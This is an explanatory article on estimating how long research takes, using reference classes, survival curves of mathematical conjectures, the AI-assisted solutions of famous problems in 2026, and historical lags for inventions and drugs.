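# Estimating how long research will take from the history of science and from judgement

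## What goes into an estimate of how long research will take?

A research timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach a stated research goal, such as proving a conjecture, curing a disease or building an artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human abilities. It is most useful when it gives a probability for each date, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. Funders and governments want these numbers to help them decide what to support and how soon to prepare. Nobody can directly measure how much longer unfinished research will take.

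Forecasters combine a record of past cases, a model and subjective inputs. The record might show how long each of a hundred earlier conjectures stayed open. The model is a rule that connects the record to the new case; the simplest rule is that the new conjecture will behave like an average old one. Subjective inputs are numbers or choices that somebody sets by judgement to fill the remaining gaps, such as which old conjectures to include in the comparison or a guess that the new one is twice as hard.

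Estimates that use more mathematics still depend on judgement. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed in *Intuitive Prediction* that intuition enters even a computer simulation, because somebody has to choose the variables, their weights and their starting values.

### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster can take the inside view, working from details of the case at hand such as the plan, the people and the obstacles they can foresee. Or they can take the outside view and look at how similar cases turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to be informative.

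Daniel Kahneman learned the distinction from his own failure, which he describes in the book excerpt *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, the members each wrote down how much longer the draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had done from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others, recalled that about 40% of those teams never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke. He argues only that the outside view, with a well-chosen class of comparable projects, puts a forecast in the right region, and the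 team's guess of two years was far from it.

Kahneman and Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to run to plan even though they know that similar projects usually ran late. Part of the explanation is that a plan succeeds on time only if nothing goes wrong, and many small risks add up. If a project has twenty independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%, yet each looks negligible to a planner who considers it alone.

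Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went badly. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, so the inside view ranked the cases well even though its estimates were too short. In a later experiment Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience with the new prediction, and the bias disappeared.

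That suggests combining the two views, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a five-step recipe for it. Choose a reference class, find the distribution of its outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the new case, judge how well such intuitions predict results, and then pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, zero for pure guesswork and one for perfect foresight. Suppose similar projects took 20 years on average, a team expects to need 5, and ρ is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.2 × (5 − 20), or 17 years. A team with a better record of predictions would have a higher ρ, so its corrected estimate would be closer to its own prediction.

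Planners of large construction projects use a related procedure called reference class forecasting. They identify a class of past projects, work out the probability distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution (Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts for transport had not improved in 70 years. A client can use the distribution to choose how much risk to accept. On Flyvbjerg's later figures for rail, a budget needs an extra 40% for a 50% chance of being enough, and an extra 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

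Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method's results were generally positive but mixed. Some critics blame overruns on complexity and honest error more than on optimism. This dispute matters less for research timelines, because a record of late finishes is informative whatever caused the delays. Choosing the reference class is a more serious difficulty. Members of a broad class differ too much from the new case, while a narrow class has too few members for statistics. Some projects also have no predecessors. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so one group that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Flyvbjerg concedes that unfamiliar technologies make the class harder to choose, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent,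 which much research aims to produce.

### Annual chances and half-lives

Records of research are often lists of problems, some solved and some still open. Two numbers summarise such a list. The annual chance of success is the probability that somebody solves a given open problem within a year. The half-life is the time researchers take to solve half of a set of open problems.

If a problem has the same chance p of being solved each year, the probability that it is still unsolved after t years is (1 − p)^t. At the half-life H, this probability is one half, so p = 1 − 2^(−1/H). In a hypothetical set of problems with a half-life of 50 years, each problem has an annual chance of about 1.4%, and its chance of being solved within 20 years is 1 − 2^(−20/50), or about 24%. Multiplying 1.4% by 20 would give 28%, which is too high because the 1.4% chance applies in a given year only if the problem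 is still unsolved.

It is a strong assumption that the annual chance of success is constant. It implies that a problem unsolved for a century has the same 24% chance of being solved in the next 20 years as a problem posed yesterday. A century of failure may be evidence that a problem is hard, and some models, including semi-informative priors, lower the annual chance as failures accumulate. But the chance could also rise over time if the field has been growing and its tools improving. The list of dates alone rarely settles which is right, so this choice also requires judgement.

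### What a median date leaves out

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks success is as likely as not. For the invented problem, it is 50 years away, but the forecast also gives a 10% chance of a solution within 8 years and a 10% chance that the problem is still open after 166. An engineering programme that everyone expects to finish in 45 to 55 years has the same median but a much narrower range. Somebody who needs ten years to prepare could safely ignore the programme for decades, but ignoring the problem would be risky because it might be solved before they were ready.

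A median can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert answered 2050, assuming that the agreement would come before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it would. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is only a rough way to combine two medians. Even under the assumption, the dates were widely spread, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Fox's answer was also conditional, since his seven to ten years applied only to the teams that finished.

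Kahneman and Tversky argued that for many decisions the extremes matter more than the best estimate, and that people judge extremes badly. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value should fall outside that range 2% of the time. In the studies available in 1977, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.

### Testing the inputs

Because judgement sets so many of the inputs, a reader needs to know how much the estimated date moves when those inputs change. Testing this is called sensitivity analysis. A toy model with two inputs can show how it works and where it can mislead.

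Suppose a goal needs 3,000 researcher-years of further work and 100 researchers are working on it. Dividing the work by the number of researchers gives an estimate of 30 years. But the work might take anywhere from 1,500 to 6,000 researcher-years, and the staff might average anywhere from 50 to 200 people.

The common method is to change one input at a time and hold the other at its central value. A second method is to change both together in a Monte Carlo simulation, where a computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing every input at random from its range each time, and collects the results. For the table, the two inputs are drawn independently, each from a range of half to double its central value, with the draws spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

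| What changes | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work only | 15 years | 60 years |
| Number of researchers only | 15 years | 60 years |
| Both, at their extremes | 7.5 years | 120 years |
| Both, Monte Carlo, middle 80% of runs | 14 years | 65 years |

Changing one input at a time gives a range of 15 to 60 years, but a quarter of the Monte Carlo runs fall outside it. This happens because the estimate divides the amount of work by the size of the staff, so extra work adds more years when the staff is small. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, make the same point about investment models that multiply price by quantity, where changing one factor at a time misses their joint effect.

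The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) show in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, 42% failed to explore this space properly.

Saltelli and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers tend to conflate. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the results spread, and a plain Monte Carlo simulation is enough for that. Sensitivity analysis, in their stricter sense, identifies which input is responsible for the spread. They measure this by the share of the variance (the usual statistical measure of spread) that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of one input. In the toy model, each input alone accounts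 for about 46% of the variance, and the remaining 7% or so comes from the two acting together. Counting the researchers would therefore remove nearly half of the variance and leave the rest.

Neither analysis covers assumptions the modeller never varied. If the goal turns out to need an idea that adding staff cannot produce on schedule, the division is wrong, and the table does not show by how much.

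### AGI and the singularity

Most published models of this kind forecast AGI or something close to it. AGI is broadly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the literature contains dozens of non-equivalent definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and distinguishes this from economic value. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to be commercially available and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

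The choice of milestone can move the estimated date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Rewording a question about the same milestone moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

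"Singularity" has two meanings. The mathematical meaning is the date at which a fitted growth curve becomes infinite. Exponential growth never does this, because its doubling time stays fixed. But if an economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then in 4, and so on, the intervals add up to 32 years, and the curve becomes infinite at that point. The other meaning is a period in which AI improves AI and progress becomes far faster, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 account of an "intelligence explosion". This does not require anything to become infinite, and a forecaster can expect either kind of singularity without the other.

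Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive rely more on judgement than forecasts of how long a bridge or even a proof will take, because there is no earlier arrival to put in a reference class. Forecasters also have no resolved forecasts of human-level AI to learn from. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters gave well-calibrated ranges for the next day's temperature, which they attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasters with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

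Inside-view and outside-view models can give very different dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts from around 2022 of when AGI, or AI with comparably large effects, would arrive. Biological anchors, an inside-view model, had a median of 2052, while semi-informative priors, an outside-view model, had a median after 2100. To combine the available models, staff members weighted each by how far they trusted it. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.42 and semi-informative priors 0.50, while a colleague gave them 0.83 and 0.08. The weighted average of all the models had a median of 2089, but Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method could affect such a result more than the weights did.

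## How long have mathematical problems waited for a solution, and does that record still hold?

Mathematicians keep unusually good records of unfinished work. A conjecture, meaning a statement that has been proposed but not proved, usually has a known starting date, and a proof or counterexample usually gives it a clear end. A forecaster can therefore use a list of old conjectures to estimate the half-life and annual chance of success that a forecast needs. In 2026, AI systems helped to solve problems that had been open for generations, which put those estimates to a severe test.

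### The AI Impacts record

AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, wanted to know how long mathematical conjectures stay open because open theoretical problems in AI may resemble them. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved. In 2020 it updated the entries whose status had changed and drew a survival curve, which shows the fraction of conjectures still open at each age.

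To account for conjectures that are still open, the study drew the curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Leaving the open conjectures out would make the typical wait look too short, and counting them as permanent failures would make it look too long.

In an example with five invented problems, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, B after 30 and D after 80, while C is still open at age 40 and E at age 120. At each age when a problem was solved, the estimator multiplies the running product by the fraction of problems that stayed open, counting only those that were open and under observation when they reached that age.

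| Age | Event | Problems under observation | Estimated fraction still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A solved | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 30 | B solved | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 40 | C drops out, still open | 3 | 0.60 |
| 80 | D solved | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 120 | E drops out, still open | 1 | 0.30 |

The curve first falls below one half at 80 years, so the estimated median wait is 80 years. Using only the three solved problems would give a median of 30. The estimate includes Problem C for the 40 years it was under observation, and relies on the assumption that its prospects after that are the same as those of D and E.

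AI Impacts fitted an exponential curve to its survival curve and got a half-life of 117 years, which the study's summary gives as "about 100". The group had to leave out the last point, where the fraction of conjectures still open reaches zero at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function it used works with logarithms and zero has no logarithm. A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero only if the longest wait on the list ended in a solution. The fitted curve has 1.2% of conjectures still open at 750 years, so the omitted point would not have contradicted it.

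The formula from the previous section, p = 1 − 2^(−1/117), gives a conjecture about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year. At that rate, about 11% of conjectures would be resolved within 20 years of being posed, and about 37% would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis when it was resolved in 2026. With the rounded half-life of 100 years, those figures become 13% and 31%.

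### Which conjectures people remember

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that made it into the record. The record used here includes only conjectures that Wikipedia's editors still thought worth mentioning in 2014. Bergal, the study's corresponding author, names several ways this selection could distort the half-life. Some would make it too long and others too short.

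People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make research look faster than it was. Suppose mathematicians posed 100 conjectures a century ago and have solved 50 of them, so the true half-life is 100 years. If editors remember all the solved ones and only half of the open ones, the list holds 50 solved and 25 open, and the half-life appears to be 63 years.

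Hard conjectures, on the other hand, are more notable, since one that a colleague settles within a month rarely gets a name. If editors leave out half of the solved conjectures in the same example but keep all the open ones, the apparent half-life rises to 171 years. This selection makes research on conjectures in general look slower than it is, although it may suit a forecaster who cares only about famous problems.

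Bergal also suspects that people remember very recent solutions too well. This matters only if the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has changed. If they pose more than they used to, many recently solved conjectures had not been open for long, so including too many of them makes the estimated half-life too short.

The last hundred years of the curve are based on few conjectures, but a simple fit gives each point there the same weight as a point based on many. A handful of old cases could therefore tilt the whole line in either direction.

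### What a constant chance assumes

A good exponential fit means that the annual chance of a solution did not change much with a conjecture's age. This is surprising if conjectures differ in difficulty, because the easy ones should be solved first. If half of all conjectures had a half-life of 25 years and the other half 400 years, the average chance of a solution would be about 1.5% in the first year. After a century, nearly all the easy ones would be solved, and the average chance for those still unsolved would be about 0.35%, even though no conjecture had become harder.

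If the fit is right, something must have offset this sorting. The growth of the field and its tools is a plausible candidate, because the hard conjectures that stayed open longest were also worked on by more mathematicians with better tools. The 0.6% would then be the net result of two opposing trends, and would stop being constant as soon as one of them sped up or slowed down. The data may also include too few old conjectures to show a decline.

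Years are also a poor measure of effort. Generations of leading mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, while an obscure question in an old paper might go forty years without anyone spending a week on it. A survival curve would count each year the same for both.

### The famous problems of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, lie on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code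 and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

OpenAI's internal model had solved another of the great problems in September, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down under a smooth outside force. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes both November proofs and a similar one for the Euler equations, which apply to fluids without viscosity.

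Two other well-known conjectures had been disproved earlier in the year. In May OpenAI's model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and said Claude had discovered it.

| Problem | Posed | Age when solved | Share the AI Impacts curve leaves open at that age |
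|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 years | 37% |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 87 years | 60% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 years | 62% |
| Navier–Stokes | 2000, as a prize problem | 26 years | 86% |

None of these ages is unusual. If the old curve were still right, solved problems would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% in the last column, and four cases between 37% and 86% fit that well enough. The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The French mathematician Jean Leray was already studying the Navier–Stokes question in 1934, and counting from then would make the problem 92 years old.

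The number of solutions in 2026 does not fit the old rate. Showing this requires a set of problems that was fixed in advance and includes those still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute created such a set in 2000, when it chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians should have solved 7 × (1 − 2^(−25/117)), or about one, by the end of 2025, and they had solved exactly one, the Poincaré conjecture. The expected number for 2026 at that rate was 6 × 0.6%, or about 0.04, but there were two. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted Navier–Stokes as the second Millennium problem ever solved, and the Riemann hypothesis was the third.

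If each of the six open problems independently had a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, the probability of two or more solutions in that year would be about 1 in 2,000. Seven problems are a small set, and a test chosen after seeing the results should be discounted somewhat. The problems were also not independent, since AI models of the same generation contributed to both solutions. But a new tool that improves the odds on many problems at once is inconsistent with a constant annual chance, so this lack of independence is also evidence against the old rate.

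### The Erdős problems

A much larger set comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996 and offered prizes from $10 to several thousand dollars for some of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. The list had grown to nearly 1,000 entries, including solved problems, so dividing by 1,000 understates the rate at which open problems were solved. Even so, the result is 6.7% a year, eleven times the rate for the Wikipedia conjectures.

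Most of this happened before AI models could do much research mathematics. A forecaster who compared the 2026 Erdős solutions directly with the 0.6% would therefore attribute to AI a gap that mostly existed already.

The Wikipedia list consists of conjectures that became famous, often because attempts to settle them failed. The Erdős problems were collected because Erdős posed them, and they range from quick puzzles to deep questions. Many had received little attention, so a first serious attempt could succeed. Most also come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas.

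Some of the problems listed as open had already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A survival curve that took the solution date from the website would have overstated the wait by 48 years. The 111 changes of status include such rediscoveries, so they overstate how many problems were newly solved in those twenty months. Barreto and Price did get a new result for Problem 728 on 4 January 2026.

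By August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. These totals do not give a rate of solution since October 2025, because Bloom kept adding problems while other people were solving them. News of successes does not give a rate either. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI developers announce successes but rarely failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". This is survivorship bias again, here caused by companies choosing which results to make public.

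Solution rates are available for a few sweeps whose researchers stated how many problems they tried. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for the same share of problems to be solved if their half-life were 117 years.

| Sweep | Problems tried | Newly solved | Share | Equivalent time at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team led by Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% | 1 year |
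| Second DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% | 4 years |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% | 5 years |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | about 234 | 6% | 10 years |

The January team also found forgotten solutions to nine other problems, which are not in the table. The May sweep covered only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. It cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

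The third sweep is the closest in the table to a test on famous conjectures. Bloom picked the 68 problems from the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. On the old curve, it would take five years for two of 68 problems to be solved. The shares in the table don't show a trend, because both the models and the difficulty of the problems changed from one sweep to the next.

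### A sweep across mathematics

OpenAI's October release, which covered many problems besides Erdős's, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 research problems that the model had attempted (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classed 63% of the groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the groups. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, too few to alter the comparison.

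According to Leech and colleagues, the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list by the website ProofAtlas. At the old rate, about three of the 500 would be solved in a year, and solving 90 would take 33 years. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) resembles the Wikipedia conjectures more than the Erdős list does, because it ranks problems by importance across all of mathematics. But language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs, and ProofAtlas warns that the result is not an expert consensus.

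This release also shows the weakness of counting in years. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. A problem open for decades might have received little more than three hours of concentrated attention in some of those decades, and thousands of problems could now get that much in one campaign.

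The hardest problems took far more work. One of the most striking October results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, excluded zeros from part of the region where they might have been. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for that result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work to produce the full proof in November.

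### Forecasting after the rate has changed

Adding the new solutions to the old curve would mostly hide them. For example, if 100 conjectures have been open for a combined 10,000 years, with 59 solved and 41 still open, the half-life is 117 years. If researchers and AI then solve 10 of the remaining 41 in the next year, each open conjecture had a 24% chance of being solved that year. But the half-life for the whole record falls only to about 101 years, because the centuries before AI outweigh the year that matters most to a forecast. A forecaster who suspects a change should calculate the rate separately for each period.

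The new period is very short, though. Two solutions among six Millennium problems are consistent with an annual chance of anywhere from 4% to 78% (95% confidence interval). The bottom of that range is about seven times the old rate, so there is good evidence that the rate has changed but very little evidence of how much.

It also matters whether 2026 was the first year of a new rate or a one-time gain from problems that suited the new tools. The table applies both possibilities to a conjecture that is open today, using the 18% from the ProofAtlas list and the 6% from OpenAI's full solutions.

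| Assumption | Chance of a solution within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| The old rate continues | 11% | 117 years |
| One more sweep solves 18% of problems, then the old rate returns | 27% | 84 years |
| 6% of open problems fall every year | 70% | 11 years |
| 18% of open problems fall every year | 98% | 3.5 years |

An AI sweep tends to solve the easier problems, so those left are harder on average than the original set. OpenAI's model left more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems without a result. Human effort could also shrink. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was "no point anymore" once AI had started on them. If other mathematicians stop trying too, a given conjecture's annual chance of being solved will depend more on whether an AI company chooses to try it.

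The case for a lasting change is that the tools are improving, so one model's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge released the proof about three months later. While models keep improving at this speed, a steady rate of 6% or more seems more likely than a return to 0.6%, but this is a judgement about AI progress, which cannot be drawn from the record of old conjectures.

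## How long does it take for a possible invention to appear?

An invention has several possible starting dates, unlike a conjecture, which usually has a known one because somebody wrote it down. The length of the wait depends on which date the forecaster picks. For the aeroplane, which the Wright brothers first flew under power and control in December 1903, the possible starting dates are centuries apart.

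| When the clock starts | Event | Wait until 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody states the goal | Leonardo da Vinci sketches flying machines in the 1480s | More than 400 years |
| Somebody describes a design that could work | George Cayley draws a craft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799 | 104 years |
| A key component exists | Nikolaus Otto builds a four-stroke engine in 1876 | 27 years |
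| The successful team begins serious work | The Wrights take up the problem in 1899 | 4 years |

Each of these is a correct answer to a different question. Counting from Leonardo mostly measures how early people began to wish for flight, while counting from 1899 leaves out everyone who tried before the Wrights and gave up.

A forecaster can also measure the time from an invention's first working version to its practical use. The first scheduled passenger airline to fly aeroplanes opened in January 1914, ten years after the Wrights' flight. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that people often switch between time scales like these and make badly wrong predictions. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if one step is very hard.

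Forecasters would especially benefit from knowing how long inventions take to appear once they are possible, because they could then separate the wait for the necessary science and components from the wait for somebody to combine them. If people usually combine them quickly, a forecaster should concentrate on what is still missing. But nobody records the date on which an invention becomes possible, so somebody has to judge it afterwards.

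### Potter's 190 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 for judgements of this kind on about 190 inventions. He had taken the inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for an earlier essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, keeping only those made between 1800 and 1970.

For each invention, Potter asked when a skilled team could first have built it within five years. He asked for both the earliest date at which success was plausible and the date by which the job would have been straightforward.

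Potter got usable answers for 166 inventions. Of these, 64% appeared within 50 years of first becoming plausible, and 90% within 50 years of becoming straightforward. If the 24 inventions without a usable answer had all taken more than 50 years, the shares would be 56% and 78%.

The gap between possibility and invention shrank after 1900. There were more engineers by then, many of them employed in industrial laboratories to look for new products, and news of useful components travelled faster. Later inventions also relied more on recently invented parts. The first vacuum tube dates from 1904, so the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s cannot have been possible for much more than 40 years before they were built. The shorter gap is therefore only partly evidence that people had become quicker to see what was possible.

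Some of the long waits were in medicine, where anaesthesia was delayed even though the materials were available. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery because it dulled pain. Surgeons were still operating on conscious patients in 1844, when the dentist Horace Wells had a tooth pulled under the gas.

### Judging when something became possible

Potter's figures are partly subjective. The dates of the inventions come from the historical record, but an AI model estimated when each invention became possible.

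To estimate when the aeroplane became possible, a judge has to imagine a skilled team at an earlier time and ask what it would have lacked. The Wrights ran a bicycle business and solved the problems of wing shape and control in about four years, using gliders and a home-made wind tunnel. A skilled team might have done the same decades earlier. The engine is harder to date because it had to be both powerful and light enough to lift. Otto's 1876 engine was a heavy factory machine, and Gottlieb Daimler didn't build a light, fast-running petrol engine until 1885. A judge who thinks the aeroplane needed a petrol engine could therefore choose 1885, which makes the wait 18 years, until the Wrights flew in 1903.

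Another judge might think steam would have been enough. John Stringfellow built a small steam-powered model aeroplane in 1848, and in 1890 a steam engine lifted Clément Ader's full-sized machine off the ground for a short, uncontrolled hop. If a good team could have built a light enough steam engine by 1850, the wait was 53 years. The two judges agree on the history, but they put the aeroplane on opposite sides of Potter's 50-year line because they disagree about whether a good team could have built that engine.

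Hindsight can also distort estimates of when an invention became possible. Anyone judging today whether a team in 1850 could have achieved flight knows that flight is possible and that control in the air was the problem to solve, but the team would have had to find that out. This makes early dates look more plausible than they were, so the estimated waits are too long. Histories of technology can have the opposite effect, because they tend to present each invention as the natural result of whatever came just before it. A model that learned from them may estimate that an invention became possible too close to the date it appeared.

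Potter checked the answers for accuracy. These checks can catch factual errors, like a component dated twenty years too early, but they can't determine whether the imaginary team would have succeeded. Asking the model again only shows whether its answers are consistent.

Potter's earlier essay, which counted how often several people had worked on the same invention, provides some indirect evidence that many inventions appear soon after they become possible. If inventions were typically possible for a century before one exceptional person noticed, two people would rarely succeed independently at about the same time. Of the 190 inventions, 105 had more than one serious effort or workable description, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. For example, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed jet engines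 independently in the 1930s.

The support is limited because Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and some were far apart in time. In England and Scotland, inventors made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Those attempts could mean that the reaper was possible for 45 years and only needed a better design, or that it was not yet possible and dozens of people tried too early.

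The same difficulty arises when somebody describes an invention long before anyone builds it. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs applied to patent its own in 1948. Potter thinks the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly have made Lilienfeld's version impossible to build. If so, most of the 22-year gap was a wait for better materials.

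### Measured waits in medicine

Medical researchers have used documents to measure how long research takes to reach practice, so they don't have to imagine a team that never existed. They still have to choose where to start and stop measuring. Three studies each found a lag of 17 years, and people often repeat that number as a general fact. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few were comparable and that the three studies had measured different parts of the process.

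Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), in *Life cycle of translational research for medical interventions*, worked backwards from 32 prominent treatments. They selected treatments with at least one study that claimed a benefit, was published between 1990 and 2004, and had been cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they found the earliest paper on preparing, isolating or synthesising the substance, or the earliest patent if that came first.

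The median time from that first description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took 14 to 44 years, according to the passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*. The median was 27 years when the researchers counted from the first description of any substance in the same class.

Some of these treatments later turned out not to work, or to work less well than the famous study had reported. Their median lag was 44 years, compared with 17 for treatments whose results held up. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits. A forecaster who wants to know how long real successes took should use the 17-year median rather than the headline figure of 24 years.

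A critic argues in *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) that the citation threshold also favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases, and points out that the list omits bone marrow transplantation and the antibody drugs used against cancer.

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started the clock earlier and let a formula choose the date. They took the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014 and identified the target of each, meaning the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. They then counted the papers published on each target over the years and fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total:

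log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number of papers by year t, L is the eventual total, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth. The curve turns upwards most sharply at t₀ − 1.32/r, which the researchers call the technology's initiation. It levels off most sharply at t₀ + 1.32/r, when they call the technology established. If there will eventually be 10,000 papers on a target, initiation comes at about the 7th paper and establishment at about the 1,400th.

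The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, about 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. Most of the wait therefore came before anyone tested the drug in people. The FDA approved none of the 102 drugs before research on its target was established. Drugs that entered trials after that point took 8.5 years on average to win approval, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier.

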